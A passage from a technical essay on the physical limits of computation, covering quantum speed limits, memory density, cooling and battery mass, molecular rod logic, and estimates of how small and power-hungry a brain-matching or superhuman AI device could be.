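Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify whether they mean conventional or reversible hardware. Cannell accepted in the comments that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", and said he expects reversible computers to eventually beat the brain's energy efficiency. His critic accepted that hardware that dissipates its signal energy needs about 1 electronvolt per bit. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone will build reversible hardware, which can't be determined from thermodynamics. Cannell and Yudkowsky care about the answer because it affects how far AI hardware could improve once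 it matches the brain.

Even among conventional machines, Cannell's argument shows only that the brain is efficient for its own design, because Cannell assumes the brain's million kilometres of wiring and its 10^14 or more synaptic operations per second. A machine that did the same tasks with shorter wires or fewer operations would have a lower minimum power. A conventional chip at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the maximum efficiency of CMOS could perform 10^15 4-bit operations per second on 0.2 watts, a hundredth of the brain's power, if it kept its data next to its arithmetic units. If matching the brain takes 10^17 operations per second, the same chip would need 21 watts, slightly more than the brain uses.

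## Quantum limits on speed and storage per gram

The limits so far mostly concern heat, and a computer that erased nothing and had no friction could in principle avoid them. Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even such a machine, because a system needs energy to change quickly. Mass is a form of energy, so there is a maximum speed per gram. A related limit restricts how many bits a gram can store.

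### The fastest possible change

Two quantum states are orthogonal if a single measurement can always tell them apart, like the 0 and 1 of a bit. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs at least a time t to move from one state to an orthogonal one:

t ≥ h/4E = πħ/2E

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy, h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), and ħ is h/2π. The proof is short:

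1. Any quantum state is a mixture of components with definite energies E_n and weights p_n that add up to 1. Each component oscillates at a frequency of E_n/h.
2. The overlap S between the state at the start and the state at time t is the sum of p_n exp(−2πi E_n t/h). It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are orthogonal.
3. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S, where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts.
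4. When S is 0, both parts are 0, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

A system with energy E that alternates between two states can flip at most 2E/πħ times per second, or 6 × 10^33 times per second per joule. Margolus and Levitin found that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can change state at most half as fast, or 3 × 10^33 times per second per joule.

An older bound has the same form but uses the spread of the system's energy instead of its average. A system must obey both bounds. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that a system can reach both exactly if its energy spread equals its average energy.

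The theorem concerns the energy a system holds, not the energy it uses up, so a machine that recovered a joule after each operation could reuse it.

Some quantum computers already work near this limit. Ishida and Hasegawa (2025), in *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, timed jobs on an IBM processor that flipped one quantum bit (qubit) up to 500,000 times. Each flip took 32 nanoseconds, which requires at least 5.2 × 10^-27 joules. Drive strengths reported for similar qubits imply energies of 3.3 × 10^-27 to 3.3 × 10^-26 joules, so the processor has little room to flip faster without more energy. This minimum is 500,000 times smaller than the Landauer bound at room temperature. The processor uses more energy than the minimum because its control signals weaken about a million-fold on their way into the refrigerator, and the lost energy becomes heat.

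### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd used the faster of the two rates because a simple logic gate only has to flip a bit. Dividing the energy among more gates does not change the total rate, since each gate slows down in proportion.

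To estimate the memory, Lloyd calculated the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy. The radiation would hold about 2 × 10^31 bits and have a temperature of 590 million kelvin, roughly 40 times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Each bit could flip more than 10^19 times per second, or about 10 billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross the machine, so distant parts would have to work almost independently.

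Compressing the machine would shorten these delays but reduce its memory. At the extreme, a one-kilogram black hole would hold 4 × 10^16 bits, about 5 petabytes, and evaporate in roughly 10^-19 seconds. Lloyd notes that nobody knows whether a black hole could compute.

Even the litre-sized version is not a practical design, because Lloyd assumes complete control over matter in the state of a nuclear explosion. Correcting errors would also produce heat. The surface could radiate away the entropy of only about one error per 10^10 operations, and doing so would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. At that rate, the machine would use up the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that it would have to run well below its maximum speed.

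Ordinary computers are far slower because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms and because they use huge numbers of electrons for each bit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the energy of one operation in a modern transistor at about 10^-16 joules. By the theorem, that much energy would allow 6 × 10^17 flips per second, over 100 million times the clock speed of a typical processor.

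### Bremermann's limit

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit decades earlier. In *From Self-Organizing Systems-1962* (Bremermann 1962), he conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply, and "processing" means sending bits through the channels inside the machine, such as those between memory and the arithmetic unit.

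The modern form of Bremermann's limit divides the energy of a mass, mc², by Planck's constant, which gives c²/h per unit mass, or 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. Lloyd's figure, 4c²/h per unit mass, is exactly four times as high because the two limits count different events. Lloyd mentions criticism that Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. *$100\pm\Delta t$ Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) likewise distinguishes uncertainty relations, which concern measurements that are incompatible with each other, from speed limits, which concern the shortest time in which a system with limited energy can change.

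### How many bits fit in an atom

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, given its size and energy. It came from the study of black holes, where physicists wanted to make sure that matter falling in could not violate the second law of thermodynamics. For a sphere of radius R containing energy E, the bound is:

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* applies the Bekenstein bound to a carbon atom with a mass of 2 × 10^-26 kilograms and a radius of 0.15 nanometres. The atom's energy, mc², is 1.8 × 10^-9 joules, which gives a limit of about 10^8 bits. The book also gives a maximum processing speed of 10^26 bits per second, assuming that every bit can change in the time light takes to cross the atom. The Margolus-Levitin limit for the same energy is about a tenth of that speed, so the Margolus-Levitin limit applies.

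The Bekenstein bound is too loose to be a useful guide to storage. It would allow about 10^42 bits in Lloyd's litre, tens of billions of times more than the radiation could hold. *Limitations on Quantum Information from Black Hole Physics* explains that a system's thermodynamic entropy gives a tighter limit because it counts the states actually available. For graphite at room temperature, the standard value of 5.7 joules per kelvin per mole is almost exactly one bit per atom, 100 million times less than the bound for a carbon atom. Engineers can store even less in practice.

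### A gram of carbon that stays solid

Lloyd's main figure assumes that all of the computer's mass is converted into energy. A more relevant calculation uses only about 1 electronvolt per atom, roughly the energy of a chemical bond.

- One gram of carbon contains 5 × 10^22 atoms.
- At 1.6 × 10^-19 joules each, they hold 8,000 joules of available energy, about twice what a gram of TNT releases.
- At 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule, the maximum is about 5 × 10^37 operations per second.

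This is 10 billion times lower than the limit for a gram converted entirely to energy. Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is similar. He assumes about 10^25 atomic nuclei per kilogram, each storing one bit and performing 10^15 operations per second, which gives a total of 10^40 operations per second per kilogram.

If the gram of carbon can shed 1 watt of heat at 300 kelvin, it can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second.

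| One gram of computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| All mass available as energy (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^47 |
| Bremermann's limit, c²/h | 1.4 × 10^47 |
| Carbon with 1 eV per atom | 5 × 10^37 |
| Bit erasures at 1 watt and 300 K | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| NVIDIA's GB200 rack, 4-bit arithmetic at its sparse peak | 1.1 × 10^12 |

For a computer that erases a bit with each operation, the heat limit is about 10^17 times lower than the quantum limit. At the quantum limit, one gram of such a computer would release 1.4 × 10^17 watts, close to the total power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Better cooling cannot close this gap, since even removing a million watts per gram would leave the heat limit more than 10^11 times below the quantum limit. The GB200 rack releases about 0.09 watts per gram. A gram that erased 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second would need to hold only 6 × 10^-14 joules in its gates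 to satisfy the theorem.

Only reversible computing could make the quantum limit the tighter one, because it avoids the minimum heat of erasure. To run at 5 × 10^37 operations per second on 1 watt, the gram could erase no more than one bit in every 1.4 × 10^17 operations and lose no more than 2 × 10^-38 joules per operation to friction of any kind. The best simulated reversible circuit, from Sandia, loses about 10^20 times as much per device per cycle.

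Correcting errors would use up the same allowance because, as Reilly and Lloyd point out, it means getting rid of the entropy the errors introduced. If each operation fails with a small probability ε, it adds roughly ε log2(1/ε) bits of entropy, so the 1-watt gram could tolerate about one error in 10^19 operations. Conventional chips are more reliable than that because they use high energy barriers, but they lose the barrier energy at each switch. On IBM's quantum processor, about one single-qubit operation in 10,000 fails. Heat therefore limits any foreseeable computer to speeds far below the quantum limit, even if its logic is reversible.

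### Does the theorem limit useful work?

The theorem limits how often a system reaches an orthogonal state. Lloyd counts each such change as one operation, which is natural for a conventional computer because changing any bit from 0 to 1 produces an orthogonal state. A quantum computer can perform an operation without reaching an orthogonal state.

*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a theoretical machine that can compute quickly however little energy it has. One set of qubits does the calculation, and another acts as a clock that records which step comes next. The clock is in a quantum superposition of many values, spread over a range about as long as the whole program. The machine is therefore at many stages of the calculation at once, and moving the clock forward by one step barely changes the overall state. Jordan adds steps that do nothing at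 the beginning and end of the program, so that the machine starts with no work done and usually finishes with all of it done.

The machine passes through only about three orthogonal states during the entire run, whether the program has a thousand steps or a billion. The number of steps per second per joule therefore grows in proportion to the program's length, without limit. The steps still happen in the right order because their uncertain timings are correlated.

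Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, reached a similar conclusion with one qubit. A qubit has many non-orthogonal states between 0 and 1, and Sinitsyn gives a problem that a machine using these states can solve faster than a conventional computer under the same energy limit.

Other physicists have accepted the objection. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine the speed of computation. In *Complexity Is Simple!* (2017), Cottrell and Montero argue that Lloyd's bound holds for classical computers, including parallel ones, but not for machines whose gates change the state only slightly. They give an example in which a system reaches a final state of any complexity in a single Margolus-Levitin time. The example assumes that someone can create an interaction that leads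 directly to that state, which could be as hard as the original computation. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) also notes that Lloyd's bound assumes orthogonal gates.

Jordan's designs can run arbitrarily fast only if the forces between the qubits grow with the length of the program. If the forces have a fixed strength, a longer program lowers the energy the machine needs but doesn't make it faster. Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this and whether any such machine could tolerate noise, so his result does not show that a real machine could be arbitrarily fast. The basic version also needs about one clock qubit for each step.

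He suggests a limit could instead come from how closely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. Atoms in graphite are about 0.2 nanometres apart on average, and light covers that distance in 7 × 10^-19 seconds. If each atom performed one operation in that time, a gram of graphite could perform 7 × 10^40 operations per second. That is about 1,500 times the theorem's figure for carbon, and even further above the heat limit.

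*Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) suggests that conventional machines face a stricter limit than the theorem implies. If the mechanism that applies a computer's gates one after another behaves classically, the rate of operations grows at most with the square root of the power, so 100 times the power gives at most 10 times the speed. A mechanism in a suitable quantum state could make the rate grow almost in proportion to the power, even if the computer runs ordinary programs on ordinary bits. Woods proves that such machines are possible in theory but does not establish the power at which the advantage would begin, and expects useful versions to be hard to build. The machines would still release heat in proportion to their power.

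## Building small: memory, heat removal and molecular devices

Very little of the mass of today's computers does computing. An H100 chip is 814 square millimetres of silicon, about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, and weighs 1.5 grams. Eight of them weigh 12 grams, but NVIDIA's board of eight weighs 24 kilograms. Most of the rest is cooling metal, circuit board and power converters. Even inside the chip, the transistors and wires occupy only the top few micrometres. The mass of a small computer therefore depends mainly on its memory, cooling and power supply.

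### Bits per gram

NVIDIA's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory in eight stacks. Each stack covers roughly 1.2 square centimetres and is about three-quarters of a millimetre high, so it weighs about 0.2 grams and stores 1.3 × 10^12 bits per gram. Published figures for its memory bandwidth range from 19.2 to 22 terabytes per second, so the chip can read all its memory in 13 to 15 milliseconds.

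Flash memory keeps data without power by trapping electric charge. A one-terabyte microSD card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so it stores about 3 × 10^13 bits per gram. At 200 megabytes per second, reading the whole card takes 83 minutes. If the card draws half a watt, reading each bit takes about 300 picojoules.

DNA is far denser, at about 10^9 bits per cubic micrometre, or roughly 6 × 10^20 bits per gram, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski recovered files stored in DNA at 215 petabytes per gram, or 1.7 × 10^18 bits per gram. A pocket sequencer reads about 400 DNA letters per second through each of some 500 pores and draws a few watts, so reading each bit takes around 10 million picojoules.

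Physicists at Delft University of Technology stored about 8,000 bits in 2016 by moving single chlorine atoms on a copper surface. Each bit occupied about 1.3 square nanometres, but reading a block of 64 bits with a scanning microscope took a minute or more. The bits lie in a single layer, so the copper underneath determines the mass. At this density, a copper sheet one millimetre thick would hold 9 × 10^13 bits per gram, only three times as many as the flash card.

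| Memory | Bits per gram | Reading speed | Energy per bit read |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 bits/s per stack | 6 to 7 pJ |
| Flash card | 3 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^9 bits/s per card | About 300 pJ |
| DNA, as demonstrated | 1.7 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^5 bits/s per sequencer | About 10^7 pJ |
| Atoms on 1 mm of copper | 9 × 10^13 | About 1 bit/s | Mostly the microscope's |

A model with a trillion weights at 4.5 bits each needs 4.5 × 10^12 bits, which would fit in 3.5 grams of HBM4, 0.14 grams of flash or 3 micrograms of DNA. If the model uses every weight for each token, reading them once takes 13 to 15 milliseconds from HBM4, 47 minutes from one flash card and four months with one DNA sequencer. Reading many flash chips in parallel would cut the delay, but at 300 picojoules per bit, reading the weights would still take 1,350 joules per token, compared with about 29 joules from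 HBM4. A device can use dense storage for records it seldom reads, but it needs heavier memory for weights it uses constantly.

Building the weights into the processor takes even more mass per bit. At 4 bits per weight, Taalas's chip holds about 2 × 10^10 bits per gram, 60 times fewer than HBM4, though its silicon also does the arithmetic. Grinding the chip down to 50 micrometres, roughly the thickness of one layer in a memory stack, would increase its bits per gram by a factor of 15.

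### Why small devices are easier to cool

A cube of side L and density ρ has a mass of ρL³ and a surface of 6L². If each unit of surface can shed heat at a rate q, then:

power per gram = 6q/(ρL)

A one-gram cube of silicon is 7.6 millimetres wide and has 3.4 square centimetres of surface. A one-kilogram cube is ten times wider and has 1,000 times the mass but only 100 times the surface. The smaller cube can therefore release ten times as much heat per gram.

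The rate q depends on the coolant. When a surface is 40 degrees warmer than the room, still air removes about 0.05 watts per square centimetre, including radiation, and a fan raises this to about 0.3. Liquid-cooled plates remove much more. Rubin draws 2.3 kilowatts and has about 17 square centimetres of processor silicon, so its plate removes roughly 75 to 135 watts per square centimetre, depending on how much of the power goes to the memory. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford University pumped water through microscopic channels in the back of a silicon chip and removed 790 watts per square centimetre, with a temperature rise of 71 degrees.

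| Cooling | Watts per cm² | One-gram cube | One-kilogram cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 0.05 | 0.17 W | 17 W |
| Forced air | 0.3 | 1 W | 100 W |
| Liquid plate | 100 | 340 W | 34 kW |
| Microchannels | 790 | 2.7 kW | 270 kW |

The last two rows assume that heat can reach the surface. If a cube of side L and thermal conductivity k produces power P evenly, its centre is hotter than its surface by about 0.056 P/(kL). For solid silicon under a liquid plate, this is 17 degrees in the one-gram cube and 170 degrees in the one-kilogram cube. Larger devices therefore need internal coolant channels or a flatter shape. One gram of silicon in a sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick has 86 square centimetres of surface and could shed about 4 watts in still air.

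### Would a smaller brain overheat?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that cooling is one reason the brain is not smaller. He uses the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which a surface radiates a given power:

T = (power per unit area / σ)^¼

Here σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. He assumes the brain radiates 10 watts from 0.01 square metres, which gives a temperature of about 364 kelvin, or 91 °C. Shrinking the brain tenfold in each dimension at the same power would divide its area by 100 and raise the temperature to around 1,180 kelvin. Shrinking it a hundredfold would raise it to about 3,750 kelvin.

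Cannell's starting area is too small. A 1.3-litre sphere has a surface area of 0.058 square metres, almost six times that figure. More importantly, brains and chips lose little of their heat by radiation. Blood cools the brain, and metal or liquid cools a chip.

Commenters on Cannell's argument proposed using the conduction law instead, which makes the temperature difference proportional to P/L, where P is power and L is linear size. Cannell says the energy lost in wires is proportional to their length. If wires use all the power, shrinking L tenfold also divides P by ten, so the temperature difference doesn't change.

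Cannell replied that each unit of coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat, that halving the radius quarters the surface while at best halving the heat, and that the energy used by synapses does not fall as the brain shrinks. These points are correct, but they don't produce anything close to 1,180 kelvin. If wires and synapses each use half of the brain's 20 watts, a tenfold shrinkage would cut the total to 11 watts and make P/L 5.5 times as large. The commenters estimate that the brain is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than its blood, so the difference would rise to about 14 degrees, which would kill a brain but not harm a chip.

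The coolant requirement is also small. A quarter of a gram of water per second, warming by 10 degrees, removes 11 watts. The shrunken brain's surface would release about 2 watts per square centimetre, a fiftieth of what a liquid-cooled plate can handle. After a hundredfold shrinkage, the figure would be about 175 watts per square centimetre, which would require something like microchannels. Engineers could therefore cool a much smaller brain of the same power, although a warm-blooded animal could not.

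Cannell estimates that running a brain-like machine a thousand times faster, at megahertz rates, would raise its power to the 10-kilowatt range. A machine that was both fast and small would soon produce more heat than any of these coolers can remove.

### The mass of coolers and batteries

A liquid plate only moves heat to another place, where a radiator must release it to the surroundings. To release 340 watts into still air, the one-gram cube would need about 6,800 square centimetres of radiator. Made of aluminium sheet half a millimetre thick, with air on both sides, that radiator would weigh about 460 grams. With a fan, the radiator would weigh 77 grams, excluding the fan and the pump. Large machines have similar overheads. NVIDIA's GB200 rack weighs 11 grams for each watt it draws, not counting the building's cooling equipment.

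A portable device must also carry its energy. Good lithium-ion cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so running a device for a day takes 96 grams of cells for each watt it draws.

| Average power | Energy for one day | Battery mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 W (one-gram cube in still air) | 4 Wh | 16 g |
| 1 W | 24 Wh | 96 g |
| 20 W (human brain) | 480 Wh | 1.9 kg |
| 2.3 kW (Rubin chip) | 55 kWh | 220 kg |

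In every row except the brain's, the processor is far lighter than its battery, so efficiency matters more than circuit size for a device that works away from a power socket. At Rubin's peak efficiency, a one-kilogram battery could support about 1.6 × 10^14 4-bit operations per second for a day. The brain avoids much of this weight because its fuel stores more energy per gram than a battery does. At 20 watts, it uses 1.7 megajoules a day, which the body can get from about 110 grams of glucose, using oxygen from the air.

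### A rack, a phone and a brain

Apple rates the A17 Pro processor in its iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second for neural networks. The phone weighs 187 grams, but the processor is about a square centimetre of silicon and weighs at most 0.2 grams.

| What is on the scale | Mass | Operations per second per gram |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 1.36 tonnes | 1.1 × 10^12 (4-bit, sparse) |
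| Whole phone | 187 g | 1.9 × 10^11 |
| Phone processor, silicon only | 0.2 g | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Rubin, silicon and memory stacks only | About 5 g | 7 × 10^15 (4-bit, dense) |
| Human brain | 1.5 kg | 7 × 10^9 to 7 × 10^13 |

The phone's figure is lower than the rack's partly because the phone carries a screen and a day's battery, and it can hold its peak speed only briefly before it gets too hot. The bare Rubin silicon has several thousand times the rack's performance per gram, and at least 100 times the brain's even at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain. However, the silicon would burn out within seconds without a cooler. Better packaging and cooling could therefore make computers much lighter without better transistors, if a power supply is available.

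### Drexler's rod logic

Much smaller machines might compute with moving molecules. The best-known design is the "rod logic" in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a book that proposes building machinery with every atom in a chosen place. Stiff rods about a nanometre wide slide through a solid housing, and a knob on one rod either blocks a crossing rod or lets it pass. If two input rods can each block the same output rod, the output rod moves only when both knobs are out of the way. Depending on where the knobs sit, this makes an AND gate or a NOR gate, and NOR gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

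*Nanomedicine, Volume I* summarises Drexler's calculations. A gate occupies about 16 cubic nanometres and a one-bit register about 40. His example computer has a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide, and weighs 10^-13 grams. It performs about 10^9 operations per second on 60 nanowatts, which is 1.7 × 10^16 operations per joule.

Each gate loses 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, about 220 times less than the Landauer bound. It can go below the bound because sliding a rod out and back erases nothing. The registers do erase bits, and if each one resets every cycle at exactly the bound, they use 29 nanowatts, about half the total.

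The design's main advantage is its small size. It performs less than four times as many operations per joule as Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible CMOS, although one of Drexler's operations may do more computation. But his computer performs 10^22 operations per second per gram, a million times as many as the bare Rubin silicon.

Nobody could run a gram of it at that speed, because it would release 600 kilowatts from a cube less than a centimetre wide. That is about 135 kilowatts per square centimetre, 170 times the microchannel record above. A single computer is easy to cool because it releases only 6 watts per square centimetre. To cool large numbers of them, Drexler proposes branching pipes that carry refrigerant at nearly the speed of sound. With an ordinary liquid-cooled plate, fewer than one in a thousand of the computers could run at once.

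### Links and rotary joints

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) replaces sliding parts, which rub against each other, with stiff bars joined by pivots. The basic part is a parallelogram of bars that can stand upright, for 0, or lean over, for 1. A "lock" connects two parallelograms with an extra bar. When one leans, the extra bar tilts and jams the other, so they can never both be 1.

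The second part, a "balance", is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle. If a lock holds one end still, pushing the middle moves the other end, so the inputs determine which of two paths a push from the clock follows. Locks and balances can form a NAND gate, memory and reversible gates without springs, gears or clutches.

In a molecular version, the bars could be carbon nanotubes and the pivots single chemical bonds. Merkle and colleagues modelled part of a gate with 120,695 atoms, measuring 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, almost 400 times the volume of Drexler's gate. They calculate a loss of 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per joint at 100 megahertz, and about ten times as much for a complete lock.

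A gram would contain about 5.6 × 10^17 such locks. If all of them moved 100 million times per second, friction in the joints would release only 1.3 watts, which a fan could remove. If each movement also erased a bit, the gram would release at least 160 kilowatts. The design therefore needs fully reversible logic to keep its advantage. Running it more slowly would reduce the energy used per operation but require more mass for the same throughput, as in adiabatic circuits.

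### Friction and thermal motion

The friction figure comes from Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*. They simulated a hypothetical joint at 300 kelvin and inferred its drag from the size of its random thermal movements. The calculation covers a rotor attached to nothing else. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that attaching bars to the rotor could change the drag and that neighbouring rotors could interact.

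The clock may lose more energy than the joints. If it puts only 1 kT into each lock and recovers 99.9% of it, the lost 0.1% is still about 170 times the calculated friction. If Norton is right about thermal fluctuations, the clock would lose far more, about 3 kT per step.

In an online exchange, a critic raised a similar objection to rod logic, arguing that sliding, colliding rods should lose about 1,000 times more energy than Drexler calculated, because his figure is already near the best that a flawless block of diamond could achieve. If its gates lost 1,000 times more energy, Drexler's example computer would perform about 8 × 10^13 operations per joule, only five times Rubin's peak.

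The same critic first suggested that thermal motion could shift a rod by about 0.7 nanometres during a cycle, enough to cause errors. A defender pointed out that in Drexler's design a stop holds each rod firmly at the end of its travel. The critic accepted that this would avoid the problem if it worked as described, but still considered the noise and energy loss unrealistically low. Larger, slower parts would help, but the design would lose the small size that makes it attractive.

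Simulations give the designers some support. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye modelled small molecular gates in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) and found that the gates worked reversibly if each layer finished before the next started. Waiting for each layer is slow, because the circuit can handle only one calculation at a time.

In a second study, *Pipelined information flow in molecular mechanical circuits leads to increased error*, Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2023) ran all the layers at once. The circuits then lost records they needed to run backwards. Parts sometimes pushed against each other, and in a two-bit circuit each clash took about 75 kT of extra work, more than 100 times the Landauer bound. Running more slowly made clashes rarer but did not reduce the extra work per clash. In a chain of four gates at 2.87 gigahertz, the last gate gave a wrong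 output in 3.4% of runs in one phase.

The researchers then redesigned the part that connects the gates and added a component that imitated stored records. Energy loss again fell in proportion to speed, and no errors appeared even at three times room temperature. But they ran only about a thousand simulations per test, too few to detect an error rate much below one in a thousand, and a useful computer needs a rate closer to one in 10^25.

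### What exists and how anyone would make the rest

Nobody has built a molecular computer of either kind. The closest achievements described in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* are single parts. In 1996 researchers at IBM in Zurich used a microscope probe to slide ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper surface like the beads of an abacus. That year another group made a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size and operated it with a probe. Larger mechanical logic also exists, including sliding gates about 30 micrometres long from the University of Minnesota in 1990. Merkle and colleagues calculate that standard micromachining could put their logic on a chip 2.8 centimetres square with the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971.

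Manufacture is the most serious obstacle. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a machine placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. The usual answer is to use many machines in parallel, but making a gram per day would take about 600 billion of them, so most proposals have the first machines build more. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote him in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and reply with a design for a molecular assembler.

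Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but cells work in water with flexible proteins, whereas Drexler's designs need rigid parts with every atom in place. No known law of physics forbids making such parts, but nobody has shown how to make them in quantity. Participants in the Foresight Institute's (2023) workshop on molecular machine tools were still choosing among basic approaches, including a molecular 3D printer, molecular building blocks and assembly with microscope probes.

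## How small a superhuman device could be

At the efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate as the ceiling for CMOS, a chip could perform 10^15 4-bit operations per second on about a fifth of a watt. Since 10^15 is a plausible figure for matching the human brain, it is tempting to conclude that a superhuman AI could run on something the size of a phone. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A superhuman system needs some number of operations per second, R, and some amount of memory, M.
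2. Hardware can perform some number of operations per joule, e, so the device draws R/e watts.
3. The power determines the mass of the cooler and battery, and M determines the mass of the memory chips.

Engineering data give good estimates of the masses, and physics and device models put some limits on e. The values of R and M are mostly guesses.

### Power for the arithmetic

The table covers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith considers plausible for matching the brain. For today's efficiency, it uses NVIDIA's figure for a whole Rubin facility, 1.4 × 10^13 dense 4-bit operations per joule. The last two columns assume that each operation erases 100 bits and loses no other energy.

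| Operations per second | Today | CMOS ceiling | 100 erasures at 1 eV | 100 erasures at the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.7 W | 2 mW | 0.16 mW | 0.003 mW |
| 10^15 | 70 W | 0.2 W | 16 mW | 0.3 mW |
| 10^17 | 7 kW | 21 W | 1.6 W | 29 mW |

The CMOS ceiling accounts for wires and about 300 switches per operation, so it requires more power than 100 erasures at 1 electronvolt. Only the last column is a limit set by physical law, and it applies only to logic that erases 100 bits per operation, so reversible logic could go below it.

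Estimates of how much computation the brain does span a factor of 10,000, while the gap between today's chips and the CMOS ceiling is a factor of about 340. The power required also depends on numerical precision. If the system needed 16-bit numbers, 10^15 operations per second would take about 600 watts today and 3.4 watts at the ceiling.

### Power for the memory

Counting only a small device's arithmetic is misleading. Suppose a model uses 50 billion 4-bit weights for each token and writes 100 tokens per second for one user. Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that people think at about 10 tokens per second, so this model would think roughly ten times as fast.

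- **Arithmetic:** 50 billion weights × 2 operations × 100 tokens per second = 10^13 operations per second. At today's efficiency this takes 0.7 watts.
- **Memory:** 50 billion weights × 4 bits × 100 tokens per second = 2 × 10^13 bits per second. At the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for DRAM, reading them takes 100 watts.

Improving the arithmetic to the CMOS ceiling would save less than 1% of the total. Better memory would save far more, as the table shows. The battery column assumes lithium-ion cells.

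| Memory | Energy per bit | Power to read the weights | Battery for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 5 pJ | 100 W | 9.6 kg |
| Proposed memory stack with shorter paths | 1.45 pJ | 29 W | 2.8 kg |
| DRAM bonded to the processor | 0.66 to 0.88 pJ | 13 to 18 W | 1.3 to 1.7 kg |

A model with a trillion weights, only 50 billion of them used for each token, would fit in a few grams of HBM4 memory chips. With ordinary DRAM, the device would be a desktop computer that needs a power socket. With bonded memory, it could be a heavy laptop. A phone that ran all day would need the weights stored right beside the multipliers, which takes much more silicon per weight.

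Such a device could produce more output per watt by running several copies of the model at once. Ten copies could share each fetch of the weights, so the arithmetic would rise to 7 watts while reading the weights would still take 100 watts. Each copy's key-value cache would add some memory traffic.

### What the brain shows about the requirement

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough with the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He also assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Estimates of the memory needed vary widely. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich in which storing every synaptic weight would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program regenerated the connections at every step. Cannell puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes in *Contra Yudkowsky on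 Doom from Foom #2* (2023). At the density of HBM4, the memory would weigh about 60 grams on Cannell's figure and 60 kilograms on Izhikevich's.

At Cannell's figure of 10^14 synaptic operations per second, a machine that fetched a 4-bit weight from DRAM for each operation would use 2 kilowatts on memory access alone, a hundred times the brain's total power. Copying the brain's method on ordinary hardware would therefore produce a large, hot machine.

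The number of operations is also a poor measure of ability. Cannell points out that 10^25 FLOP could produce an intelligent system, a weather simulation or noise, depending on the algorithm. He attributes the success of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to the simplicity of Go, which a small, fast network can model completely. A device that is superhuman at one narrow task can therefore be very small. The brain provides a rough estimate of the resources needed to match people at science, planning and persuasion together, but not of those needed to surpass them.

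### Could better algorithms need far less?

In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a skilled designer could build general intelligence with fewer total operations by using a chip's ability to do a billion sequential steps per second, compared with about 100 for neurons. Some calculations do get easier with more sequential steps. A machine that has to find the sine of an angle in two steps needs an enormous table of answers, while one allowed 200 steps can calculate it with almost no memory.

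Cannell replies that a chip running one instruction at a time leaves nearly all its transistors idle, and that the successful AI systems are highly parallel networks. This is a good argument against purely serial machines, but a weaker one against a parallel machine that also uses long chains of steps, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem before answering.

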